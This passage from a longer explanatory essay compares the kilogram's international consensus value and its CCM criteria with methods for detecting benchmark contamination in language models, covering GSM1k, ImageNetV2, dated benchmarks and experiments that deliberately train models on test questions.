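The reference values have been rising since 2019, but the consensus value has been falling because the oldest result drops out of the average each time a new one is added. In 2026, a result of −10.7 µg replaced the pilot study's +12.4 µg, which lowered the average by nearly 8 µg even though the new result was the closest to zero of the three comparisons.

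Under the CCM's rules, a change between consecutive comparisons will be "reviewed and, if necessary, limited to ± 5 µg". The task group reviewed this change and applied the limit. The CCM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026) therefore subtracts 5 µg from the previous value of 1 kg − 7 µg, giving a new value of 1 kg − 12 µg. A cylinder with exactly the mass the prototype had before 2019 now counts as 12 µg less than a kilogram. Institutes apply the change by subtracting 5 µg from values based on the 2023 consensus and do not need to send their standards to Paris.

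The limit is meant to keep the kilogram steady for users while the experiments are still improving and institutes join or leave. An average of three results can jump because the participants changed or one laboratory corrected a mistake, even when no weight has changed.

In this case the limit probably did no harm. The reference value of −18.8 µg will drop out of the average after the next comparison. If the new reference value is again about −10.7, the average will be −12.2, almost exactly the value now in use. A full step to −15 would then have been partly reversed. Adding 15 µg to PTB's 2019 and 2021 results to correct for its fault would also bring the average near −12. The reference values for those years would rise to about −14 and −11, and the average of the three comparisons to −11.8. The CCM did not give this as a reason, and the size of the fault in those years is uncertain, so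 the close match with −12 is partly luck.

The limit also slows the correction of large errors. If the experiments established that the consensus value was 20 µg out, correcting it in steps of 5 µg would take four comparisons, or about a decade at one every three years. The words "if necessary" leave the task group free to allow a larger step, but the rule gives no test for when it should.

### The criteria for independent realisation

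The CCM has set four criteria for ending the second phase, which Stock, Davidson and Fang list:

- (a) At least five consistent realisations, each with an uncertainty of no more than 40 µg in a kilogram, agreement with the reference value, and consistent results in two consecutive key comparisons.
- (b) At least three of these with an uncertainty of no more than 20 µg.
- (c) Both independent methods among them.
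- (d) A difference of less than 5 µg between the consensus value and the latest reference value.

The CCM has not published a verdict on the 2024 results, so the check below is only a calculation from the published figures. A result counts as agreeing with the reference value if its deviation from that value is no larger than the deviation's expanded uncertainty, which is twice its standard uncertainty.

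Criterion (d) is met, since −12 µg and −10.7 µg differ by only 1.3 µg. The unlimited average of −14.9 µg would also have passed. Of the ten participants, all but Switzerland have uncertainties below 40 µg, and nine agree with the reference value. Eight do both, and they include silicon spheres and Kibble balances, so there are enough experiments for (c) and for those two parts of (a).

Only Canada's result disagrees with the reference value. It is 20.2 µg higher, and the expanded uncertainty of that deviation is 19.8 µg. This decides criterion (b), because only Canada, NIST and PTB have uncertainties of 20 µg or less, and excluding Canada leaves two. Japan's uncertainty of 21.0 µg is too large for it to be the third.

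The margin of 0.4 µg is less than the 1 µg the BIPM allows for the position of a standard on its balance. Even if ten independent results all have correct uncertainties, the chance that at least one falls outside its expanded uncertainty is more than a third. The CCM could therefore reasonably treat Canada as having passed. But Canada was also outside the limit in 2021 (its deviation was 19.0 µg and the limit 16.7 µg), and it was 15.4 µg above the reference value in 2019. Three deviations of similar size in the same direction look more like a lasting offset than chance. This hardly shows in the chi-squared test, although Canada alone contributes 2.9 of the total of 5.5.

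How the CCM reads the requirement for two consecutive comparisons matters even more. The requirement could mean that an experiment's own results should agree from one comparison to the next, and Stock, Conceição and colleagues found that all of them do. It could also mean that an experiment should agree with the reference value both times. PTB's 2021 result did not, because it was 31 µg low with an expanded uncertainty of 24 µg. Under this second reading, NIST is the only one of the three precise experiments that qualifies, and criterion (b) fails regardless of how the CCM treats Canada's 0.4 µg. If the 40 µg limit also has to hold in both comparisons, only NIST and Japan satisfy (a), although China and the BIPM exceeded the limit in 2021 by only about a microgram.

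The closest thing to a ruling is a discussion at the CCM's June 2025 meeting, when members had seen only preliminary results. Martin Milton, then the BIPM's director, pointed to the requirement for two comparisons and to criterion (d), and thought at least one more comparison would probably be needed. Davidson agreed and said all the criteria would probably be met if the results stayed consistent in the next comparison. This fits the stricter reading, in which the 2024 comparison counts as the first of two good ones.

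The BIPM's *Working Group Members*, the task group's web page, still places the third phase "in the future". The group met again in January and April 2026, but the BIPM's pages for those meetings, including *Meeting of the CCM-TGPfD-kg (2026)* (2026) for April, have no documents. The next comparison is due in 2027, and the CCM meets in May or June of that year. The last comparison ran from September 2024 to December 2025, according to the BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented from 1 March*. If the next takes as long, its results will come too late for the 2027 meeting.

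It is also undecided whether averaging will stop once the criteria are met. At the 2025 meeting, Michael Stock, who heads the BIPM's physical metrology department, asked what the BIPM's own calibrations should be based on in the third phase. One option was independent realisations, each with its own uncertainty. The others kept an international mean kilogram, with either the present uncertainty of 20 µg or a calculated one well below 10 µg.

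### The old prototype as the link

Every figure in these comparisons is an offset from the mass unit kept by the BIPM's working standards, which were calibrated against the prototype in 2014. Without this common reference, results from 2019 and 2024 could not be averaged, and nobody could tell whether an experiment had repeated its earlier result.

For this purpose the unit has to be stable but not accurate, because any mass the prototype had lost before 2014 would shift every offset equally. The working standards can also change mass, as long as the BIPM detects the change and corrects their values. In 2024 it recalibrated the more heavily used standards against the three it keeps for exceptional use, and found that it had been overestimating the masses of the heavily used ones by 3 µg.

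Stock and Davidson put the uncertainty from any undetected drift of the working standards at 5 µg for the period from 2019 to 2025. The CCM's guide attributes any shift between comparisons "solely" to changes in the realisation experiments, but the BIPM's 5 µg figure does not support that. The reference value moved by 3.6 µg between the first two comparisons and by 4.5 µg between the last two, and undetected drift could have caused either shift.

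The new realisations are not yet precise enough to detect a slow drift in the as-maintained unit. The difference between two reference values, each with an uncertainty of 6.4 µg, has an uncertainty of about 9 µg. If the unit drifted by half a microgram a year, the rate once attributed to the prototype, two comparisons would have to be about 36 years apart for the drift between them to reach twice that uncertainty. The comparisons would reveal a sudden change of 50 µg at once, which was impossible while the prototype defined the kilogram. The BIPM still relies on metal cylinders to check the new realisations for slow changes.

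## Rebuilt test sets: GSM1k and ImageNetV2

A static benchmark has no official copies, but researchers can make one later by writing new questions with the original method. If a model does worse on the new test set than on the original, its original score may be partly due to leaked answers or years of tuning to the benchmark.

Metrologists weighed the first copies of the prototype against it when all of them were new, so they could compare later weighings with a starting value. Researchers usually rebuild a test set only once they suspect the original, when it is too late to learn how models would have scored on both sets before the original was exposed. They have to show in some other way that the new set is as hard as the original, and the results depend heavily on how well they do that.

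### How Scale AI wrote GSM1k

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By June 2024 the top models scored over 95% on it. The data company Scale AI spent about $180,000 on a second version, GSM1k, which people wrote without help from language models (Zhang, Da and colleagues, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

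Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a set number of steps to solve, with the mix of step counts following GSM8K's. Other workers then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the company threw out any problem where their answer differed from it. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The answers to these problems tended to be slightly larger numbers than GSM8K's, which can make a problem harder for a language model, so the team dropped another 170 to even this out, leaving 1,205.

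To test whether GSM1k matched GSM8K, the team showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k and paid them to find the odd one out. They picked the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen people also solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k. With so few people, the difference of 0.29 has a standard error of about 0.4, or a tenth of the average, so GSM1k could be slightly easier or slightly harder.

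The closest thing to the weighings of 1889 was a test on GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predated GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues found little difference between each model's scores on the two sets. This is limited evidence that the sets are equally hard, because the largest GPT-2 got only 0.9% of GSM8K and 0.7% of GSM1k right, and a model that fails nearly every problem can't show whether one set is harder.

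### Which models did worse on GSM1k

Zhang and colleagues tested 63 models in 2024. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. The table gives some of the results in percent, with the gap in percentage points.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
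| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2 | 84.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 75.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7 | 83.5 | −3.8 |

The standard error of a gap is between 1 and 2 points for most of these models, so a 2-point gap is weak evidence by itself. The pattern within families is stronger evidence. All six of Microsoft's Phi models did better on GSM8K than on GSM1k, by 1.1 to 6.3 points, and so did every Mistral model except the largest. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same tendency less consistently. None of the GPT, Claude or Gemini models had a gap larger than one point.

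Some of these results changed when the team repeated the tests with a different prompt, which used other worked examples and another answer format. The gap for Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, while the gap for one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 to 3.5, nearly three times its standard error. A mathematics model from DeepSeek went from 3.1 points better on GSM1k to 6.4 points worse. Its GSM8K score rose from 19% to 76% with the new prompt, so the first prompt had probably failed to get usable answers from it. Zhang and colleagues found that the same model families stood out under both prompts, but the finding that a particular leading model had no gap is less secure.

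### Memorisation and the exceptions to it

Models usually assign a higher probability to text they have trained on. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated each model's log-probability per character on the GSM8K test problems. Models that assigned the problems a higher probability tended to have larger gaps between their GSM8K and GSM1k scores, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). The main text gives 0.36 as the correlation itself, but the abstract gives it as the square of the correlation, which would make the link considerably stronger.

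Several models don't fit this pattern. The Llemma models had almost no gap, even though they gave the problems a high probability and their developers had found a few GSM8K examples in the training data. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but gave the problems a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with feedback on individual reasoning steps, which may have passed on information about the solutions even if the problems never appeared in the training data. Mixtral 8x22B and its Instruct version gave the lowest and highest probabilities of any model, but their gaps were similar, at 2.0 and 2.6 points.

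So leaked problems can explain only part of the overfitting. Developers can also produce a gap by training on similar problems, or by using GSM8K scores to choose between versions of a model. A model can also have seen the test and still show no gap. Mistral Large was the only model in its family without one, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems of this kind whether or not it has seen the old ones. Even Phi-2, which had a gap of 6 points, solved half of GSM1k.

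Scale AI kept GSM1k private at first to stop it leaking too. It promised to publish the problems once three open models of separate origin reached 95%, or by June 2025 at the latest. Scale AI's GSM1k leaderboard, *Math*, is now labeled "Deprecated (as of January 2025)", and anyone can download the problems from the company's *gsm1k* page on Hugging Face. A new model may have trained on both GSM1k and GSM8K, so equal scores on the two would not show that its GSM8K score is sound.

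### The new ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same test images for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNetV2, to find out whether this tuning had inflated the scores (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

The ImageNetV2 team followed ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from Flickr that people had uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then looked at 48 images at a time and picked out those that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. Images with a high selection frequency are easier for models to classify, so the new set had to match the old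 one on this measure. For each kind of object, the team drew ten new images whose selection frequencies followed the distribution in ImageNet.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points for most models. The best one went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an influential early network, from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the ranking hardly changed, and a straight line fitted the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%.

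Each point gained on the old images therefore brought 1.11 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues had expected the opposite if tuning had caused the drop, with later models losing more because they came after more rounds of tuning. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark that they rebuilt in the same way, the slope was 1.69. They concluded that the new images were probably harder, but noted that the slope could not reveal overfitting if tuning raised every model's score by about the same amount.

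Two further test sets from the same pool of photographs showed how much the choice of images mattered.

| How the team chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched to ImageNet | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 for every image | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten highest for each object | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The team had checked the images in all three sets by hand and removed those with wrong labels. The 14-point spread was larger than the differences among nearly all the models tested. The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, slightly lower than that of the matched set in the first row. By this measure the matched set should have been slightly easier, yet accuracy on it was 12 points lower.

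### How luck made the copy harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching itself. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable an image is. Engstrom and colleagues compare the matching to sorting coins. Suppose the coins in one pile always land heads and those in the other are fair. If someone flips every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time. It will look like a rigged coin, but about half of its later flips will be tails.

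The Flickr pool contained many images that few people would recognise, so if seven of ten workers picked an image from it, there was a good chance that luck had inflated the count. Luck was less likely to explain the same result for an ImageNet image, because ImageNet's images had already passed a filter years before. By matching the measured frequencies, Recht and colleagues therefore chose new images that were less recognisable than the old ones.

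A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Engstrom and colleagues assume that true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution on Flickr and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution, which lies somewhat higher, in ImageNet. With n workers per image, the distribution in the copy is then

n/(n + α + β) × ImageNet + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × Flickr.

If α and β are both 2, a copy made with ten workers per image is 71% like ImageNet and 29% like unfiltered Flickr. With 40 workers per image, the Flickr share falls to 9%, and adding more workers reduces it further but never to zero.

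Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each image in ImageNetV2 and in part of ImageNet. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. Both figures were higher than in 2019, probably because the workers were more reliable, but in 2019 the new images had the higher average. The bias also appeared in the 2019 data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

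Reweighting the new images by the better measurements cut the drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. That estimate still had the same bias, and a standard correction reduced it to 4.6. A model of the true selection frequencies gave 3.6 points, with an uncertainty of 1.5. About 8 of the 12 points therefore came from how the copy was made.

The correction also reduced the slope to 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09. This removes the evidence that later models gained more on the new images than on the old, though there is still no sign they gained less. The remaining 3.6 points could come from tuning on the old images or from small differences in the new ones. They could also arise because two groups of workers, years apart, had approved the old images, while only the second group had approved the new ones. Engstrom and colleagues could not separate these causes.

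### Which of the two sets is responsible?

As with the American kilograms K20 and K4, a gap between an original test and its copy does not show which of the two is responsible. For a given model, leaving aside sampling error,

gap = I + D,

where I is the number of points by which the original score is inflated and D is the number of points the model loses because the copy is harder. A gap of 12 points could be all inflation or all difficulty.

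If D is about the same for two models, subtracting one model's gap from the other's leaves only the difference in inflation. Such comparisons are the best evidence that some GSM8K scores were inflated. Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo had nearly the same GSM8K score, so a harder copy should have lowered both scores about equally, but their gaps were 6.2 and 0.9 points. On ImageNetV2, all the models lost similar amounts, so comparing them gives little information about inflation.

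Subtraction can't reveal inflation that all the models share, just as weighing cylinders against one another could not reveal a loss of mass common to all of them. If GSM1k is 2 points easier than GSM8K, as the timed test with people weakly suggests, D is −2 and GPT-4o's inflation is 2.2 points, although its gap is only 0.2. To find I for a single model, researchers need either another model that certainly never saw the original test and scores well above zero, or a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on models. Engstrom and colleagues used the second approach. Researchers can also put test questions into training data on purpose, so that they know which models saw them, as in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026).

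### Scoring questions by date

Another approach uses questions with known publication dates. A model can't have trained on a question published after its training data ended, so researchers can score the model separately on questions from before and after that cutoff. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) did this with 511 programming problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, mostly on the websites LeetCode and AtCoder.

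A DeepSeek model reportedly released in September 2023 solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from that September. With about 18 LeetCode problems a month, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 12 points, so chance can't explain a fall that large. GPT-4o also did worse on LeetCode problems published after its cutoff. Mistral's Codestral scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

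Two other results count against the explanation that LeetCode set harder problems from September. GPT-4 Turbo's scores stayed fairly steady across the months, and its training data ended in April 2023, before any of the problems appeared. GSM1k lacked an unexposed model like this. DeepSeek's scores on AtCoder problems were also fairly steady, so the fall was specific to LeetCode, as one would expect if LeetCode's problems had leaked.

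*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) replaces about a sixth of its questions at each monthly update, so the whole test changes roughly every six months. It keeps the newest questions private for a month. It doesn't score models separately before and after their cutoffs. *Position* (2026) describes the same cycle and counts 58 models on the leaderboard.

Replacing questions limits leaks but makes scores harder to compare over time. In LiveBench, White and colleagues mainly replace the oldest tasks and those that are currently easiest for models. Swapping an easy task for a hard one lowers a model's score even though the model hasn't changed. The value of the consensus kilogram can similarly shift when an old result leaves the average. White and colleagues run 40 to 50 models on the new questions each time, which keeps scores within one edition comparable but doesn't make a score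 of 60% this year equivalent to 60% last year.

Comparing questions by date also leaves other differences uncontrolled. Newer questions may be harder or cover other topics, and some need facts that didn't exist when the model was trained. Developers don't always disclose a training cutoff, so researchers often use the model's release date instead. A new question can also closely resemble an old one. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025), which accompanies a benchmark with dated editions, distinguishes contamination from overtraining on a type of task. A model trained heavily on one type of puzzle will also do well on next month's puzzles, so a comparison by date would not detect that its scores are inflated.

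### Results from 2026

*LiveMedBench* (2026), a benchmark of dated medical cases, found fairly small differences. Of 38 models, 32 scored lower on cases from after their cutoff than on the full set, and the largest drop, for Kimi-K2, was 3.99%. The full set includes the later cases, so comparing earlier cases directly with later ones would show larger drops. The paper attributes the drops to both contamination and outdated medical knowledge, without separating the two.

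Forecasting questions can leak through their outcomes. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares language models' rankings on 208 forecasting questions, some of which were settled before the models' cutoffs, with their rankings on 94 that were not. The rank correlation was only 0.53. Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth and GPT-5.4 Mini from sixth to thirteenth, while the small, older LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. These shifts are consistent with leakage, since leaked outcomes would help newer models most. Some of the changes are probably due to chance, because a score of 70% on 94 questions has a standard error of nearly 5 points. The two sets also differ in content, as 46 of the 94 questions were not among the original 208.

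MaxxBench is closer to a rebuilt test. Its creators, Lo and Lo, took 89 programming tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE, changed the requirements or the starting code, and updated the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, in its own run of both versions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper presents these drops as a sign of overfitting to the familiar tasks. However, the drops of 13 and 16 points are similar enough that harder tasks could have caused both, as happened with most of the drop on ImageNetV2. Ruling that out would require testing a model that had never encountered the original tasks.

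A new benchmark that isn't matched to the old one gives even less information about leaks. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for a contaminated test. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE, and suggested that some models had been doing too well on easier, possibly contaminated tests. But DeepSWE is a different and harder test, so a weaker model could score zero on it without having seen any leaked questions.

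The clearest recent evidence that an original test has leaked comes from an experiment that needs no rebuilt copy, also described in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. The experiment gave four base models, which have had no training as assistants, a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after their answer. Some wrote out questions from the same test that were not in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K test this way, word for word and with the answers. The figure was 5.1% for Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base, 4.4% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base and 0.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

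The paper then marks every reproduced question as wrong. This lowers ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91.2% to 17.2%, and its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6%, which takes it from first to last of the four. The reduced scores are lower bounds, since the model might have solved many of those questions without having seen them.

ERNIE correctly answered about 86% of the GSM8K questions it did not reproduce (17.2 points from 19.9% of the test), compared with 92% of those it did. If the two groups are equally hard and ERNIE had never seen the questions it did not reproduce, the leak added about 5 points to its score of 91.2%. The true figure could be higher, because ERNIE may have trained on questions it could not reproduce. Testing it on GSM1k would not settle this unless Baidu shows that GSM1k, which is now also public, was not in the training data.

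## Experiments that train models on the test questions

When a model does worse on a rebuilt test, the new questions may be harder. An experimenter can rule this out by training two versions of a model on nearly the same data, including the test questions in only one version's data, and giving both the same test. Any difference in scores beyond chance then comes from having seen the questions. Training is expensive, so most of these experiments use models much smaller than those at the top of leaderboards. Researchers measure a model's size in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and its training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

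### Questions with and without their answers

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. They added no test material to the training data for one version, the text of every test question for a second, and the questions with their answers for a third. They trained each version three times from different random starts. On SQuAD, a reading test of 10,600 questions, the models with no added test material averaged 9.1 on a 100-point measure of how closely an answer matches the correct one. Adding the text alone raised this by 0.7 points (standard error about 0.1), and adding the answers as well raised it by 2.4 points (standard error about 0.4).

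Two of the other tests were uninformative because they were too hard for the models. On MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions, all three versions scored about 23%, while guessing would give 25%. On SST-2, which asks whether a sentence is positive or negative, training on the questions alone helped more than training on questions with answers, but the best version scored 54.9%, less than the 55.8% it would have scored by always answering "positive".

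In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for translation, training models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens. They inserted 9,491 examples from a 2023 translation contest into the training data 1, 10 or 100 times. Seeing the source text with its translation raised the larger model's score by up to 30 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of similarity to a reference translation, and the smaller model's by up to 9. Seeing only the source or only the translation had small and inconsistent effects. On average, gains on the inserted 2023 tests were up to 26 points larger than on the 2024 contest, which was not in the training data, so most of the improvement did not come from better translation.

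They ran each setting only once, so the figures have no error bars for variation between training runs. They also leaked tests in Wolof, Yoruba and Acehnese, languages they had not deliberately included in the training data. Even with 100 copies of the leaked tests, the larger model scored below 2 BLEU. A model apparently needs some ability in a language before leaked translations help it.

### The number of copies, model size and training data

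In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) combined questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks and removed near-duplicates. They held out 10,000 questions and inserted other groups into the training data 4, 12, 32 or 144 times. The table shows how many percentage points higher each model scored on the leaked questions than on the held-out ones.

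| Parameters | Held-out score | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 124 million | 42.2% | +5.9 | +14.7 | +38.5 | +54.2 |
| 350 million | 44.7% | +11.0 | +25.2 | +44.5 | +50.8 |
| 774 million | 49.2% | +15.6 | +32.1 | +43.8 | +46.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | +15.6 | +30.3 | +39.8 | +43.3 |

Every group had at least 2,000 questions, so sampling error in the questions gives each gap a standard error of at most about 1.2 points. At 144 copies, all the models scored over 95%, and the gap shrinks down the column only because larger models did better on the held-out questions.

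These models followed the Chinchilla rule, a guideline of about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the larger ones also had more data. Bordt and colleagues varied model size and data separately. When every model trained on 7 billion tokens, four copies of the test questions raised the smallest model's score by 5 points and the largest model's by 20. When they used only the smallest model, twelve copies raised its score by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount of data and had no measurable effect at fifteen times the Chinchilla amount.

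Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, found the same pattern in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They chose at random how often each test question appeared in the training data, from 0 to 256 times. With 100 billion tokens, one copy raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks. With 500 billion, memorisation increased more slowly with the number of copies.

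Contamination affects tests that require a written solution differently from multiple-choice tests. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test. Ten copies or fewer made little difference, but at about 100 copies scores jumped close to the maximum. A model can improve on a multiple-choice question by giving the right option a slightly higher probability than the others, but on MATH it has to reproduce a whole solution, sometimes nearly 2,000 tokens long. When the researchers sampled the models' output more randomly, the scores of the most contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40.

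### Whether the gain fades

Further training on new text can remove the advantage a model gets from seeing test questions. Bordt and colleagues added test questions to their smallest model's training data during one early stretch, then trained it on 12.5 billion more tokens. By the end, even questions it had seen 144 times gave no measurable gain. When they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new ones, the gain stopped shrinking before it reached zero.

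They also inserted four copies of four benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its scores rose by 17 points on average. Continuing through 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that rise, leaving about 2 points. On two of the benchmarks, the difference was no longer significant.

The effect of leaked questions also depends on when they appear in training. In *Hubble*, models forgot questions that appeared only in the first quarter of training, while questions in the last quarter had a stronger effect than the same number spread throughout. Both Bordt and colleagues and Kocyigit and colleagues found that evenly spread copies inflated scores more than copies concentrated at one point. Copies scattered across the web would probably be spread evenly through training, because developers usually shuffle their data.

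A gain from training on test questions can also return after it has faded. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) gave four models, with between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, 25 billion tokens of extra training and inserted five copies of GSM8K and of MBPP, a Python programming test, early in it. By the end, the contaminated and clean versions scored about the same. They then trained both versions on the benchmarks' official practice problems, which did not include the test questions. The contaminated versions scored higher again, by more than 2 points in nearly every case and by 4 in the largest.

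Those gaps are small. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the difference between two scores near 60% has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The evidence is mainly that the gaps run in the same direction across models and tests. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked answers, the contaminated versions gained only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, they also gained somewhat on related tests that had not leaked, so part of that advantage may be real skill.

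Leaks during fine-tuning can have much larger effects, since little or no clean training follows. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of six benchmarks, about 1,245 questions in all. The model averaged 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for a version trained on 15,000 clean examples. The gain was 18 points on one mathematics contest and zero on another. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025), heavier contamination raised accuracy by 2 to 79 points, depending on the model and benchmark.

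### Reworded questions

When the researchers reworded the MATH problems or changed the numbers, the small models that had memorised the originals scored close to zero, as clean models did. In *Hubble*, models trained on paraphrased MMLU questions also failed to answer the original questions.

Stronger models can score higher after training on reworded copies of test questions. Bordt and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters gained over 20 points this way. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on half of the reasoning test MuSR. They used either exact or reworded copies of the 125 questions, with solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. Both kinds of copy raised accuracy by about 20 points, and accuracy rose as much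 on the half left out of training as on the half used for it.

Memorizing individual questions can't explain a gain on unseen ones, so the model must have learned something about solving this type of puzzle, perhaps partly from Claude's solutions. Related benchmarks mostly did not improve, which suggests that the skill was narrow, but the related test for MuSR was so hard that Olmo scored close to chance. Comparing seen with unseen questions, as Bordt and colleagues did, would have shown no inflation, so detecting it required a clean version of the model.

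Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic level of contamination. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 items in Olmo's training data closely matched a benchmark question in substance. Fine-tuning with reworded MuSR questions at that rate still raised scores on unseen questions by a statistically significant 10 to 11 points.

### From small models to frontier models

Much of the disagreement between these experiments comes from how much test data the model sees, when in training it sees it, and the kind of test. One copy of the MATH test is 1.4 million tokens. A hundred copies made up about 2% of the training data of the largest model in that experiment and a fifth of the smallest model's. It would take more than 200,000 copies to make up 2% of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3. Larger models memorise from fewer copies, so far fewer would probably have the same effect,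 but the experiments don't show how many.

Frontier models have more parameters than the models in these experiments, which strengthens the effect of a leak, but they also train on more data, which weakens it. Their developers seldom publish that data, so outsiders don't know how many copies of the test questions it contained or when they appeared in training.

Bordt and colleagues tried to estimate forgetting in large models from a common training setting called weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If γ is the learning rate and λ the weight decay, the share of an early update that remains after later steps is

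w = (1 − γ₁λ)(1 − γ₂λ)(1 − γ₃λ)…

Their small models forgot faster than this formula predicts. If Llama 3 405B was trained with a weight decay of 0.1, the formula suggests that it had forgotten the first tenth of its training data by the end of training. Test questions in the other nine-tenths could still have affected its scores, and nobody has tested the formula on a model of that size.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 47 public models and 74 that researchers had fine-tuned under known conditions, some on test questions and others only on legitimate practice questions. Leaked test questions raised scores but seldom changed the models' order. A leaderboard can therefore remain useful for choosing between models after its percentages become unreliable.

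### What overlap searches miss

Developers usually look for leaks by cutting each test question into short runs of tokens, called n-grams, and searching for them in the training data. For its PaLM model, Google counted a question as contaminated if at least 70% of its eight-token runs appeared there. It could then compare the model's scores on contaminated and clean questions.

A match between a test question and training text does not mean that the answer leaked. *Lost in Inference* (2024) tested models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on logical inference between sentences and found that overlap caused virtually no inflation in their scores. The paper suggests that the search for overlap had mostly matched public texts that were used to make the questions. Bordt and colleagues found a web page with the passage from a science question and all four answer options, but no indication of which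 was right.

Filters meant to remove test questions from training data can miss reworded copies. Spiesberger and colleagues found training items equivalent to 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a programming benchmark, and to every problem in MBPP. When they ran published filters on these items, the best one removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. They had used a language model to identify the duplicates. In a sample checked by hand, the model wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of unrelated pairs but missed up to 30% of one kind of duplicate, so the true number of duplicates is probably higher.

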